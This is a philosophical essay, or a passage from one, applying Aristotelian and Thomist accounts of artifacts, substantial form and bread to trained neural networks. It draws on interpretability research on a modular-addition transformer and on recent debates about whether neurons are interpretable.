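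On Gaine's account, then, a thing can be made and still have a nature, so the fact that somebody made a network doesn't prove that it lacks one. But this doesn't show that human makers can do what God does, and Aquinas's wording suggests that he thought they could not, since he introduces the shipbuilder whose timbers move themselves only with an *as if*. He makes an exception for people who use natural powers to bring about a new substance, but whether training does this remains open.

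Suppose the shipbuilder fits every timber with a motor, a sensor and a copy of the plan, so that the pile assembles itself. The art is then in some sense in the wood. A Thomist will reply that the motors merely push the planks about, but muscles also move bones, and Aquinas says in the same commentary that nothing can alter itself unless one part of it alters another. The Thomist therefore has to add that muscle and bone are parts of a single substance, while motor and plank are separate things that someone has bolted together.

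A self-updating network raises the same problem. In SEAL, the program that adjusts the weights is outside the network if the network is only the weights and the architecture, but inside it if the network is the whole running system. We therefore have to know what the thing is, and whether it is one thing, before we can say whether its source of change is internal. For a Thomist, that depends on whether it has a substantial form, so an inner source of change cannot independently settle whether the network is an artifact.

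### Does autonomy blur the distinction?

Braden Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, thinks that AI may call for a change in the distinction between artifacts and natural substances. On the usual view, he says, artifacts are not natural substances because they lack the autonomy of living things. He defines autonomy as the degree to which something is an independent agent. He points to AI agents that now carry out tasks with very little human input, and to xenobots, tiny robots made of frog cells, which he describes as the first robots that can reproduce. He concedes that AI systems do not come to be by nature and that it would be wrong to call them natural substances outright. But since they have some properties of each class, he proposes a spectrum between the two, along which particular systems can move.

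The xenobots do not help his case much. A xenobot is a clump of living cells with no neural network running inside it, and its power to reproduce comes from the cells. It resembles Antiphon's bed if the bed had sprouted, with frog tissue in place of wood. Xenobots may be a hard case for Aristotelians, but that is because biologists built them out of something that already had a nature.

Cooper's notion of autonomy also differs from Aristotle's inner source of change. It measures how much outside help a thing needs, and a seedling needs a lot while a mechanical clock needs hardly any. Cooper recognises the problem when he discusses a wind-up toy, whose motion he calls accidental because someone else put it there. If that reason excludes the toy, it should also exclude an AI agent, however long the agent runs. But if a thing can receive a nature from its maker, as Gaine argues, then the outside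 origin of the toy's motion is not a good reason to exclude it.

He also considers what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the finality argument, which holds that an AI system will never abandon the final goal its creator gave it, because it would have no basis for doing so, and is therefore not fully autonomous. Cooper answers that AI agents already act more independently than any other artifact and that free will in machines is at least not impossible. An Aristotelian could instead answer that an oak never abandons its end either, so a fixed goal counts against free will but not against having a nature, which depends on whether the goal is the thing's own.

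A spectrum is not absurd in itself, since Aristotle already allowed for something like degrees if Marmodoro and Page are right that he saw artifacts as inferior substances. But his definition of nature depends on whether a thing has its source of change in virtue of itself or by coincidence, and it is hard to see how a source could be 60% coincidental. A system can gain abilities without getting any closer to having its source of change in virtue of itself.

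Justin Onyeukaziri (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Notions of the “Natural” and the “Artificial”*, defends Aristotle's distinction between the natural and the artificial. Artifacts, he says, have "no innate impulse to change", whereas natural things come into being and pass away through principles within them. He argues that information processing is part of this process in living things and transforms the whole being of the animal or plant from birth until death, while in an AI system it only manipulates symbols to solve problems. He concludes that information processing in AI is an extension of natural information processing, and that AI has a structure but no essence.

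Onyeukaziri argues that AI has no essence because what AI systems have in common is computation, and many other machines also compute. But dogs share sensation with cats, and nobody infers from this that dogs have no essence. His claim that processing does not change an AI system's being also looks weaker after the work on self-updating models. In SEAL, what the model writes about a passage alters its weights, and so changes what it can do afterwards. Onyeukaziri could reply that this is only a change in behaviour, since he contrasts such changes with the deeper ones that living things undergo. To defend this reply, he would have to show that the weights are an accidental form.

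The phrase about an innate impulse is his best point, and the newest experiments support it. Fan and colleagues' model could find and correct a fault in itself, but only when they opened a session, showed it its failures and asked for an edit to reduce them. Developers could give a model a standing instruction to look for its own faults and correct them. An Aristotelian who still denied that the model had an impulse of its own would need to explain how the instruction differs from a vine's tendency to heal. After Gaine's reply, it would not be enough to say that someone else had put the instruction there.

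## The matter and form of a small trained network

It is hard to judge whether a network has a substantial form without knowing what its form and matter are. Nobody can describe these in much detail for a large language model, but researchers understand a few very small networks almost completely. The best known of these does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and worked out how it gets its answers.

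### Adding by rotation

The task is addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network used in today's language models) on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had only memorized its examples. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

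When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network treats numbers as rotations. Imagine a circle divided into 113 steps. For a frequency of 14, the network turns each number into a rotation of 14 times that many steps. The sum 50 + 80 then goes like this:

- 50 becomes 14 × 50 = 700 steps, which is six full turns and 22 steps.
- 80 becomes 14 × 80 = 1,120 steps, which is nine full turns and 103 steps.
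- Together they make 22 + 103 = 125 steps, which is one full turn and 12 steps.
- 17 becomes 14 × 17 = 238 steps, which is two full turns and 12 steps, so it matches.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. A perfect match scores 1, and an answer half a turn away scores −1.

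One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one. At frequency 14, the number 25 ends up at 11 steps, only one step from the sum, and scores 0.998. The trained network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. With equal weight on each frequency, which simplifies the real network a little, the scores for 17 and 25 are:

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
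|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

A formula of this kind accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing parts of the scores. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

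They then re-examined the training and found that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped when the memorized answers faded, from about 9,400 passes on. The likely cause is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours methods that need only small weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, which people have to choose, the networks never made the jump on this task.

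### Other methods for the same sums

Training can produce methods other than rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some of the networks used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. The Clock depends on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the input counts, to multiply one input by another. When the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally, they found a different method, the Pizza.

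A Pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two numbers it has to add. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method is unreliable when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross. Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting a Pizza network down to one of its circles. It then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as the account predicts. With three circles it got 91.4%, because each circle works for some pairs on which the others fail.

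"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a fairly sharp boundary between networks that use the Pizza method and those that use the Clock method as attention is gradually increased. The boundary also depends on the network's width. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and others used lines or twisted three-dimensional curves.

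*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks still share a more abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which is an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. In the example above, frequency 14 narrows the answer to numbers about eight apart, such as 9, 17 and 25. The other frequencies narrow it to different sets of numbers, and only 17 fits all of the frequencies well.

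### What the matter is

The chip is the obvious candidate for the network's matter. Its memory cells hold electric charge, and the pattern of charge stores the weights. Training changes this pattern from a random one to the trained one, so something that already exists takes on a new arrangement. When somebody copies the weights to another machine, none of the silicon or charge moves with them, but people say that the same network now runs there. This need not be a problem for an Aristotelian, because two houses built to the same plan share a form in different bricks.

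The array of weights, meaning the places for the numbers and not their values, is one candidate for matter that stays with the network when it moves between machines. The array lasts through training and takes on one set of values after another, as wax takes on shapes. But a place for a number is not a kind of stuff, and it exists only in some memory cell or other. Aristotle does allow an "intelligible matter" for mathematical objects such as circles, but a network, unlike a circle, answers questions, and it does so only when a machine runs it.

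The Thomist reply to "grown, not built" counted the training data as part of the matter too, but the addition network makes this doubtful. Bricks stay in a house, but the finished network no longer stores the answers it memorized, and it does about as well on pairs it was not trained on as on those it was. Its examples are more like a whetstone, which sharpens a knife without becoming part of it. This would not hold for the network's first thousand passes, when it did store its examples, or for a language model that can reproduce passages from its training text.

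### What the form is

The architecture is a form of some kind, but it is not the form that training gives, because training does not change it. It was the same when the network gave random answers, when it had memorized its examples, and when it could add.

The weight values do change, and together with the architecture they fix every output. But as a description of the form, they include too much. Reordering the network's hidden units, along with their connections, would change the list of weights but none of the answers. Some of what the weights do is also useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections between components that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour or make it worse. The addition network has something similar, since its loss fell when Nanda and colleagues removed the other frequencies from its scores.

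The learned algorithm seems the best candidate for the network's form. It explains why the network gives its answers and, for a Pizza network cut down to one circle, why that network gets particular sums wrong. The same algorithm can be present in different chips and different lists of weights, much as the ratio 2:1 is the form of the octave on a string or in a pipe.

It is less clear which algorithm to name as the form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the trigonometry as the means and the composing of rotations as the underlying idea, and the remainder method is more general still. I think these levels of description are less of a problem than they seem, since a dog is also a mammal and an animal without having three forms, and Aristotle asks for the most precise cause in each case. That would favour Clock or Pizza over the remainder method. Networks that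 mix algorithms are a harder case. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks use Clock for some of their circles and Pizza for others. One of their Pizza networks also kept three extra circles that contributed little to its answers. They guess that these circles formed early to cover Pizza's weak spots and that weight decay later made them nearly inactive.

### Accidental or substantial

Aquinas asks whether the matter depends on the form for its existence. The chip does not depend on the addition network. It existed before the training and remains the same chip when it runs a spreadsheet or another network, as bronze remains bronze when a statue is recast as a bowl. The same holds if the matter is the array of weights, which existed with random values before the training. One network can also run on many chips, but this is weaker evidence, since a gardener can grow many vines from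 one by taking cuttings.

The network meets only the loose version of the criterion of irreducible powers. It can add although no single weight can, but a clock also meets this version, since no single gear can tell the time. The network fails the strict version because researchers have derived its power to add, step by step, from its parts and their arrangement.

A defender may answer that nobody has done this for a large model. But every output of a large model also follows from its weights and input by ordinary arithmetic, which the computer carries out each time the model runs. People lack a derivation they can follow, which reflects a limit in their understanding rather than a fact about the model. A biologist may expect a vine's growth to follow from its cells in the same way, but the Thomist can still deny that it does, because nobody has calculated it.

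Aquinas thought that gradual changes prepare the matter and that a new substantial form then arrives all at once. The network's late jump in accuracy resembles such an arrival, but Nanda and colleagues' measurements count against this reading, since the rotation method built up over thousands of passes before the jump. No moment in the training stands out as the arrival of a new form.

In *Virtuous AI?* (2024), Mariusz Tabaczek, a Thomist at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas, is more willing to allow irreducible features in AI, at least for the sake of argument. He imagines a spelling corrector that begins, without further instruction, to handle words outside its dictionary or patterns in irregular verbs. He says the ability may be irreducible in itself even if the maker foresees it and arranges the conditions for it.

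The addition network is a fair test of this idea because it too generalized from its training examples, to about 8,900 other pairs. The ability was new and nobody programmed it in, yet it can be explained from the weights. So Tabaczek would need a further reason to think the spelling program's ability is irreducible and not just unplanned.

Tabaczek classes AI systems as artifacts and finds it highly unlikely that anyone will design AI with properly human virtues. He complains that AI theorists define AI by its goals, such as thinking or acting as a human does, rather than by its nature, so most descriptions leave its ontology vague. This vagueness also affects the question of which object has the form.

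### Which object does the adding

The philosopher Eric Olson (2019) observes in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have argued at length about whether a computer could think but have hardly discussed which object would be doing the thinking. He thinks the best answer is the computer itself, a thing of metal, plastic and silicon, or some part of it.

He admits that this answer has strange results. If an intelligent program ran on a desktop computer for an hour, the desktop would be intelligent for an hour, and shutting the program down would destroy nobody. Sending all the data to a second computer would not move the thinker there, because the thinker is the hardware, and transferring data doesn't move hardware. Many people would rather say that starting the program brings a new being into existence.

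On one view, the thinker shares all its matter with the computer but is distinct from it, just as some philosophers hold that a statue is distinct from its lump of clay. Olson objects that two things could then be physically identical, with the same surroundings and history, though only one of them thinks.

The same puzzle arises if the machine only adds. On Olson's preferred view, the chip already exists and comes to add, as Aquinas's man already exists and turns white. That makes the trained arrangement an accidental form. Anyone who feels that the program brings a new being into existence is, in Thomist terms, treating the form as substantial. They then have to explain what happens when a company moves a running model from one machine to another, perhaps many times a day. They can say without contradiction that each move destroys one substance and generates another, but it seems implausible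 that routine file transfers generate so many substances. If the substance itself moves, it is hard to say where it goes when the company makes two copies.

Regulators face a similar question when they decide whether a retrained system is still the one they approved. The philosopher Andrea Ferrario rejects a view he traces back to Aristotle, that artifacts have no well-defined conditions for staying the same. His *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes that two AI systems are the same if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements (such as accuracy and fairness) and meet them equally well. His *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) applies this rule to a system that sorts emergency patients. Its provider retrains it on new hospital data for a month and adds new fairness constraints. Under the rule, unless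 the original requirements allowed for such changes, the old system no longer exists, even if the provider insists that it does.

By this rule, a Clock network and a Pizza network that both add perfectly would count as the same adder, unless someone's requirements mention the internal method. That may be sensible for regulation, but it does not distinguish networks by the form that training gives them. The rule also makes identity depend on what people want from a system, whereas a vine stays the same vine whatever anyone requires of it. Ferrario takes his rule to show that kinds of AI system are real kinds, but a Thomist could accept the whole rule as a good account of artifacts.

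Ferrario also reports the metaphysician E. J. Lowe's view that clocks and engines have a better claim to be real kinds than simpler artifacts. Engineering principles govern how their parts work together, somewhat as biological principles govern an organism's parts. The rotation method governs how the addition network's parts work together, so if Lowe's argument works, the network has as good a claim as a clock to be a real kind.

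### Whether the algorithm is really in the network

All of this assumes that researchers find the algorithm in the network rather than read it in. In *Reify This*, Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht (2026) doubt that this is true of much interpretability research. They call the mistake reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. They compare it to early intelligence research, in which psychologists used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce many test scores to one number, then treated that number as the cause of the scores. The same method would extract a factor from data about oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

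Weatherby and colleagues mainly criticize the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to find recurring patterns in the numbers inside a language model. A language model then labels the patterns. Weatherby and colleagues cite labels that plainly fail, such as "numeric values and related words" for a text about Homer's epic journey. They also disagree with the pope, arguing that language models are designed.

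This objection also applies to the addition network, even though it is small. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves whether or not the waves mean anything. But their experiments answer the objection, because the network failed when they removed those frequencies and improved when they removed the others. There would be no reason for this if the frequencies were only a way of summarizing the numbers.

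The evidence for large language models is newer, and researchers dispute it. Many had concluded that single units, called neurons, mix unrelated concepts, and that they therefore needed tools like the sparse autoencoder. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread the early evidence. He estimates that in one open model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without a second network, which would remove much of what Weatherby and colleagues object to. But he concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. One of his neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", and someone has to judge whether these belong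 together.

Prediction is a better check on a neuron's label than judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts, and was right 95% of the time. A bad label like the one for Homer would not have helped it. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

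*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and how they affect a model's output. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly stand for related concepts. So a fact can be present in a network without being in any one place, much as the shape of a statue is not in any one piece of the bronze.

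Nanda disputes Cammarata's claim, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center judges that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A LessWrong post by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), tested how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In one family of models, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron were readable, the whole network might still be far too large for anyone to take in.

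Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of fully understanding how networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety soon, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. An account of a large model as complete as the one for addition is unlikely in the near future.

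The dispute is mostly about how much of a network's form people can read, and the experiments make it hard to deny that there is a form to read. This supports one premise of the Thomist reply, that a network has a definite form to classify. The network may still count as adding only because people take its inputs and outputs for numbers. Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, the form could be accidental, since a statue's shape is really in the bronze and is still accidental.

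## Bread, a human product with a substantial form

Aquinas allowed an exception to the rule that artificial forms are accidental. Bread doesn't occur in nature, so by the rule its form should be accidental, like the shape of a statue. But the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation requires bread to be a substance. It holds that when a priest consecrates bread in the Eucharist, the whole substance of the bread changes into the body of Christ, while its accidents, such as its taste, colour and shape, remain.

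In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers an objection to transubstantiation based on the rule that the form of an artificial thing is an accident. Bread is artificial, so its form would be an accident, and since the accidents of the bread remain after the consecration, its form would remain too. Whatever makes the host bread would then survive along with its whiteness. Aquinas could not accept this, since he held that the words "This is my body" would be false if the substance of bread were still there.

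He replies that art can make a thing with a substantial form by using the power of nature. The baker mixes flour and water, and the heat of the fire turns the mixture into bread. His other examples are frogs and serpents. Medieval thinkers believed that some animals could come from rotting matter, and that someone who knew how could start the process on purpose.

Feser (2019), in *Transubstantiation and hylemorphism*, explains that if a loaf were only an aggregate of particles, like a pile of stones, the priest's words would have no substance of bread to act on. If each particle changed separately, it would be hard to see why the priest needs bread at all, since the same particles make up everything else. This gives a Catholic a strong reason to count bread as a substance, but the reason comes from doctrine, not from studying bread.

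### The right agent and the right material

The exception is narrow. In a passage on baptismal water, published as *On Alchemy* with an introduction by the philosopher Robert Pasnau, Aquinas says that artificial forms are accidental unless art "applies the proper agent to the proper material", as when someone sets fire to something combustible. Water that people alter, or mix with a little of something else, is still water and fit for baptism. It becomes something else only when the other ingredient predominates, as in mud. So the agent must be able to produce the new kind of thing and the material must be able to become it, and using natural powers is not enough by itself.

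Aquinas applies the same reasoning to gold. In the article of the *Summa* titled *Whether a sale is rendered unlawful through a fault in the thing sold*, an objector suggests that a merchant may sell alchemists' gold as real gold, since it serves all the same human uses. Aquinas answers that people also pay for the substance. He believes that real gold, unlike the counterfeit, cheers people up, helps against certain illnesses and stays pure for longer. But if alchemists did produce real gold, a merchant could lawfully sell it as real, because art can use natural causes to bring about natural and true effects.

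The legal historian Jan Hallebeek (2010), in *Artificial Gold, Sold as Natural*, notes that this case is hypothetical in the Latin. In an earlier work Aquinas denied that alchemists make gold at all, because the form of gold comes from the heat of the sun and they use the wrong agent, the heat of fire. Konrad Summenhart, a fifteenth-century German theologian, thought alchemists could succeed. He compared their gold to the leaves that grow in January on branches kept in water indoors, which are the same in substance as the leaves of May. Although they disagreed about what alchemists could do, both men judged the product by what it was, regardless of who had made it.

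So Gaine's point that a made thing can still have a nature applies to some human products too, and a Thomist can't call a neural network's form accidental just because people produced it. But usefulness doesn't show that a thing has a particular nature, since the objector's gold serves every human purpose and may still be counterfeit. Likewise, a network that did everything an employer wants from a clerk would not have the nature of a clerk for that reason alone.

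### The dispute over artifacts and substances

Most scholars still read Aquinas as holding that no artifact is a substance. Marmodoro and Page quote Pasnau, who says that for Aquinas all artifacts are "nonsubstances with respect to their form". The qualification matters because Aquinas counts a table as a substance on account of its wood. Stump puts the view more strongly, saying that no artifact is a substance because an artifact consists of things configured into a whole, but not by a substantial form.

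Michael Rota disagrees, citing the passage about frogs and snakes. He argues that art cannot produce a substance by its own power but can do so through natural principles, and that some artifacts are therefore substances in virtue of their form. His reading also explains the case of styrofoam, which troubled Stump, since its makers use natural powers.

This dispute is partly about the word "artifact". Rota calls anything that art produces an artifact, so for him bread is both an artifact and a substance. If an artifact must have an accidental form, as in the usual Thomist definition, then bread is a product of art but not an artifact. Jeffrey Brower accepts much of Rota's reading but suggests, according to Marmodoro and Page, that Aquinas was contrasting two ways of producing things, not sorting the products into two categories. Christopher Brown (2007), in *Artifacts, Substances, and Transubstantiation*,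 treats the combination of views as a puzzle for Aquinas. Marmodoro and Page list him with the majority.

Marmodoro and Page take a position in between. They say that a substantial form "descends" into every part of a thing, and bread passes this test because every crumb of a loaf is bread. But they call bread a "deficient" substance because its form does not bring it about. A kitten's own form governs its growth as it turns food into flesh and bone, whereas a loaf depends on a baker.

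It is not clear that Aquinas would have ranked bread lower for this reason. Gold in the ground does not make itself either; on his theory, the heat of the sun produces it from outside. Marmodoro and Page could answer that gold at least forms without anybody's skill. But Aquinas thought that real gold from an alchemist's furnace, if there were any, would be as good as gold from a mine. This suggests that being made with skill doesn't lower a thing's rank.

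In the abstract of his lecture *Aquinas on Artifacts and Artificial Forms* (2025), the Dominican physicist Thomas Davenport says there is "little clarity or consensus" on how Aquinas classifies the products of art beyond the basic contrast between natural substances and artifacts. He proposes to connect Aquinas's account of art with Aquinas's wider view of nature, and to extend that account to modern engineering.

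Even among ordinary artifacts, those made of several substances are a problem for the standard account. *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysical Structure of Artifacts* (2023) cites passages in which Aquinas says that two or more substances cannot share one accidental form. A bronze statue is a single lump, so it raises no difficulty, but a hammock made of several vines cannot have one accidental form. Perhaps each vine has its own bend, and the hammock is the vines bent and tied in this way. A network would likewise lack a single accidental form, because its weights are stored in a vast number of memory cells, often on many chips. It would then have less unity than a statue, and much less than a loaf.

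### Whether training is a kind of baking

An article in the Catholic Herald, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, applies the bread passage directly to AI. It argues that if people can produce new substances by harnessing nature, they might one day produce an intelligent one, for instance by synthesising a human genome, which it condemns as highly immoral. It denies that ChatGPT is such a case, because most of the work of making it consists in configuring components, which gives them only accidental forms. (Its other reason, that ChatGPT was bad at judging whether arguments are valid, no longer holds for the best models.)

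"Configuring components" is a fair description of building a data centre, but applying it to training begs the question, because anyone who says that networks are grown denies that people configure the weights. Training resembles baking in that developers prepare the ingredients, start the process and wait, and they no more choose each weight than a baker places each bubble in the crumb. But a hatter doesn't place each fibre in a felt hat either, and the hat's form is accidental. Training is like baking in the relevant way only if developers bring together a material that can become a trained network and an agent with a natural power to produce one from it.

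The natural agent in training is electric current, which switches the transistors and charges the memory cells. Heat turns dough into bread because of what heat, flour and water are, so the starch swells and the proteins set whatever the baker intends. Current in a chip has no comparable tendency toward any set of weights. The same current in the same chip will store a language model, a payroll or random numbers, depending on the program and the data. Unlike baking, training could also be done entirely with pencil and paper, given enough time, and produce the same weights.

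Bread also depends on a recipe that people write, as a defender may point out, but the recipe works by bringing certain natural powers together, and it fails if the cook replaces the flour with sand. A training program, by contrast, gives the same result on any hardware that does the same arithmetic.

On Aquinas's theory of mixture, as Marmodoro and Page explain it, the ingredients of a mixed body survive only in potentiality, and their qualities blend into a new one that belongs to the whole. A memory cell, by contrast, remains the same kind of thing whatever number it holds.

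The defender can reply that the real parts of a network are its units, not its memory cells. A unit that responds to "do it yourself" acquired that role in training and would lose it outside the network, much as a hand depends on its body. But having a role in a whole is not enough for a substantial form. Jeremy Skrzypek's *Thomas Aquinas on Concrete Particulars* includes thresholds among the things that Aquinas's theory treats as accidental unities. A threshold is a piece of wood in a certain location. The wood gets its role from the doorway and loses it when someone carries it off, but it does not depend on the doorway to exist as wood.

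### Chips and chemistry

Someone may object that the chips themselves are products of chemistry. Manufacturers heat silicon in oxygen to turn a layer of it into silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of glass. Heat acts on a natural material here, as in baking, so if bread has a substantial form, silicon dioxide plausibly has one too.

A Thomist can grant all of this. The iron in Aquinas's saw is also a result of art working through nature, since people use fire to extract it from ore, yet the saw's form is still accidental. Each slab of a gingerbread house is a substance that baking produced, but the house is only an arrangement of slabs. In the same way, chemistry produces the materials of a chip, and training only rearranges the charge in them.

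The objection is harder to answer for some experimental chips that store weights in phase-change memory. In these chips, a pulse of heat switches a speck of alloy between a crystalline and a glassy state, so writing a weight is a kind of heat treatment. It is doubtful whether a speck that turns glassy becomes a new substance. Even if it does, the process would produce many tiny new substances, and the network would still be the pattern they form.

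### Cavallin's condition

Clemens Cavallin, in The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, uses Rota's point about bread to explain what an artificial substance would require. He starts from Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. On this definition, an AI system that is not a substance cannot be a person, however well it reasons. He says people could make an AI system into a substance if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts, with added forces such as heat. The parts would have to lose their own substantial forms in the new whole, as hydrogen and oxygen do in water. He suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases.

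A network on ordinary chips does not meet this condition, since its parts keep their forms and its structure comes from a program and data. Quantum computers look more promising at first, because entangled particles have a joint state that does not reduce to their separate states. Some Aristotelians also think quantum theory fits their view. Robert Koons (2025) argues in *Staunch Transubstantiation and the Metaphysics of Middle-Sized Things* that it restores Aristotle's idea of potentialities that are real but not yet actual, and that the forms of ordinary-sized substances help determine which potentialities become actual. He counts wafers of bread among these substances.

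Even if entangled particles formed one substance, it would usually last only until someone measured them. The order of operations in a quantum computation also comes from the programmer, not from what the particles would do by themselves. A quantum computer might therefore meet Cavallin's demand for unity but fail his demand that the structure come from the parts.

Organic computers are a better candidate, but living cells already have a nature, and a dish of them wired to electrodes may be no more a single substance than a flock of sheep is. To meet the condition, the cells would have to grow together into one organism whose form governed them all, as happens in an embryo. The organism's structure would come from a power already present in the cells, so its makers would be more like farmers than bakers.

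## Doctors, farmers and teachers as models of training

Aquinas recognised a group of arts that, like farming, aim at results nature sometimes reaches without help. Wheat, for example, grew wild long before anyone farmed it. He explains these arts in the *Summa Theologiae*, in the first article of New Advent's *Question 117. The action of man*, where he asks whether one person can teach another. The form of a house, he says, comes into its materials by art alone, but a sick man may recover through medicine or through the power of his own body. Even when a doctor treats him, the body is the "principal agent", the main cause of the recovery. The doctor strengthens it and supplies food and medicine for it to use.

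McDonald (1958), in *The Nature of Agriculture (I)*, calls medicine, farming and teaching cooperative arts, and names health, food and knowledge as results that both nature and art can bring about. He says the products of these arts are natural things, not artifacts in the strict sense, although people may call them artifacts when thinking of how they came about. A cooperative art also has to work the way nature does. In *Question Eleven* of *De Veritate*, a set of disputed questions on truth, Aquinas observes that nature heals a man suffering from cold by warming him, and that the doctor does the same.

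An objection in *Question Eleven* draws on Augustine's comparison of the human teacher to a farmer with a tree. The objector argues that a farmer cultivates the tree but does not make it, and infers that nobody really teaches knowledge. Aquinas replies that people can still teach from outside, since Augustine meant only to deny that they teach from within, as God does. He does not dispute that the farmer doesn't make the tree, so in this tradition people do not make what they cultivate. If Leo's word "cultivated" had this sense, the developers of a network would not be its makers, and the network would not be an artifact.

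In teaching, the pupil's own reason is the main cause of learning. Aquinas holds that everyone's reason grasps certain first principles without instruction, which he calls the seeds of knowledge. Someone who works out their consequences alone acquires knowledge by discovery. A pupil goes through the same steps with a teacher's help. The teacher may offer examples or, if the pupil could not connect the principles to the conclusions alone, lay out the steps between them. The pupil ends up with knowledge like the teacher's, but the teacher has not transferred any of it.

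| Art | Main cause of the result | What the practitioner supplies | Does the result ever come without the art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The builder's art | The form of the house | No |
| Medicine | The patient's body | Warmth, food, medicines | Yes, when the body heals unaided |
| Farming | The plant's powers of growth | Tilled soil, manure, protection | Yes, in wild plants |
| Teaching | The pupil's reason | Examples and steps of argument | Yes, by discovery |

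### Active and passive potency

A potency is a capacity to become something, and in *Question Eleven* Aquinas distinguishes two kinds. A thing has an active potency for a result when a source of change inside it is strong enough to produce that result, as a sick body can produce health. It has a passive potency when its inner source is too weak and something else has to produce the result. Aquinas's example is air becoming fire, which he thought no power in the air could bring about. When the potency is active, an outside agent only helps the inner source and provides it with means, but when the potency is passive, the outside agent is the main cause.

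Something can be "strong enough" and still need supplies, as a patient needs food and a seed needs water. Aquinas says that nature uses medicines as its instruments, so the test is which agent puts the supplies to use. A body digests food and rebuilds tissue with it, while a pile of bricks needs a builder to apply the mortar.

The test identifies the main cause of a result, but not what sort of thing the result is. In Aquinas's physics, fire that turns air into fire is the main cause of the new fire, which is a natural thing. So if a network has only a passive potency for its trained abilities, training it is not a cooperative art, but the network's form could still be substantial, as bread's is. Whether it is would depend on the agent and the material.

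Aquinas holds that forms are in matter beforehand, but only potentially, and that a nearby agent has to make them actual. He rejects the view of Avicenna, the eleventh-century Persian philosopher, that a higher mind pours forms into matter and knowledge into people, while ordinary causes only prepare them to receive it. He also rejects the view that forms are already complete inside things and that outside agents merely uncover them, as a file takes off rust and shows the brightness of the iron. Describing training as "unlocking" what is latent in a network comes close to this second view. Aquinas objects that someone who removes an obstruction causes what follows only accidentally.

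### What an untrained network contributes

If nobody trains the one-weight network described earlier, its weight stays at 0.5 however long it runs, because nothing in it moves the weight toward 1.5. A larger network contains more before training, so a defender has more to cite.

The biases that designers build into an architecture are one candidate for an inner agent. Many networks for images apply the same small group of weights to every part of a picture, so even before training they respond to a whisker in the same way wherever it appears. Such biases partly explain why some architectures learn a task from far fewer examples than others do. They resemble Aquinas's seeds of knowledge, which a pupil has before any lesson. Gaine argues that a made thing can have a nature, so these biases could belong to the network even though its designers chose them.

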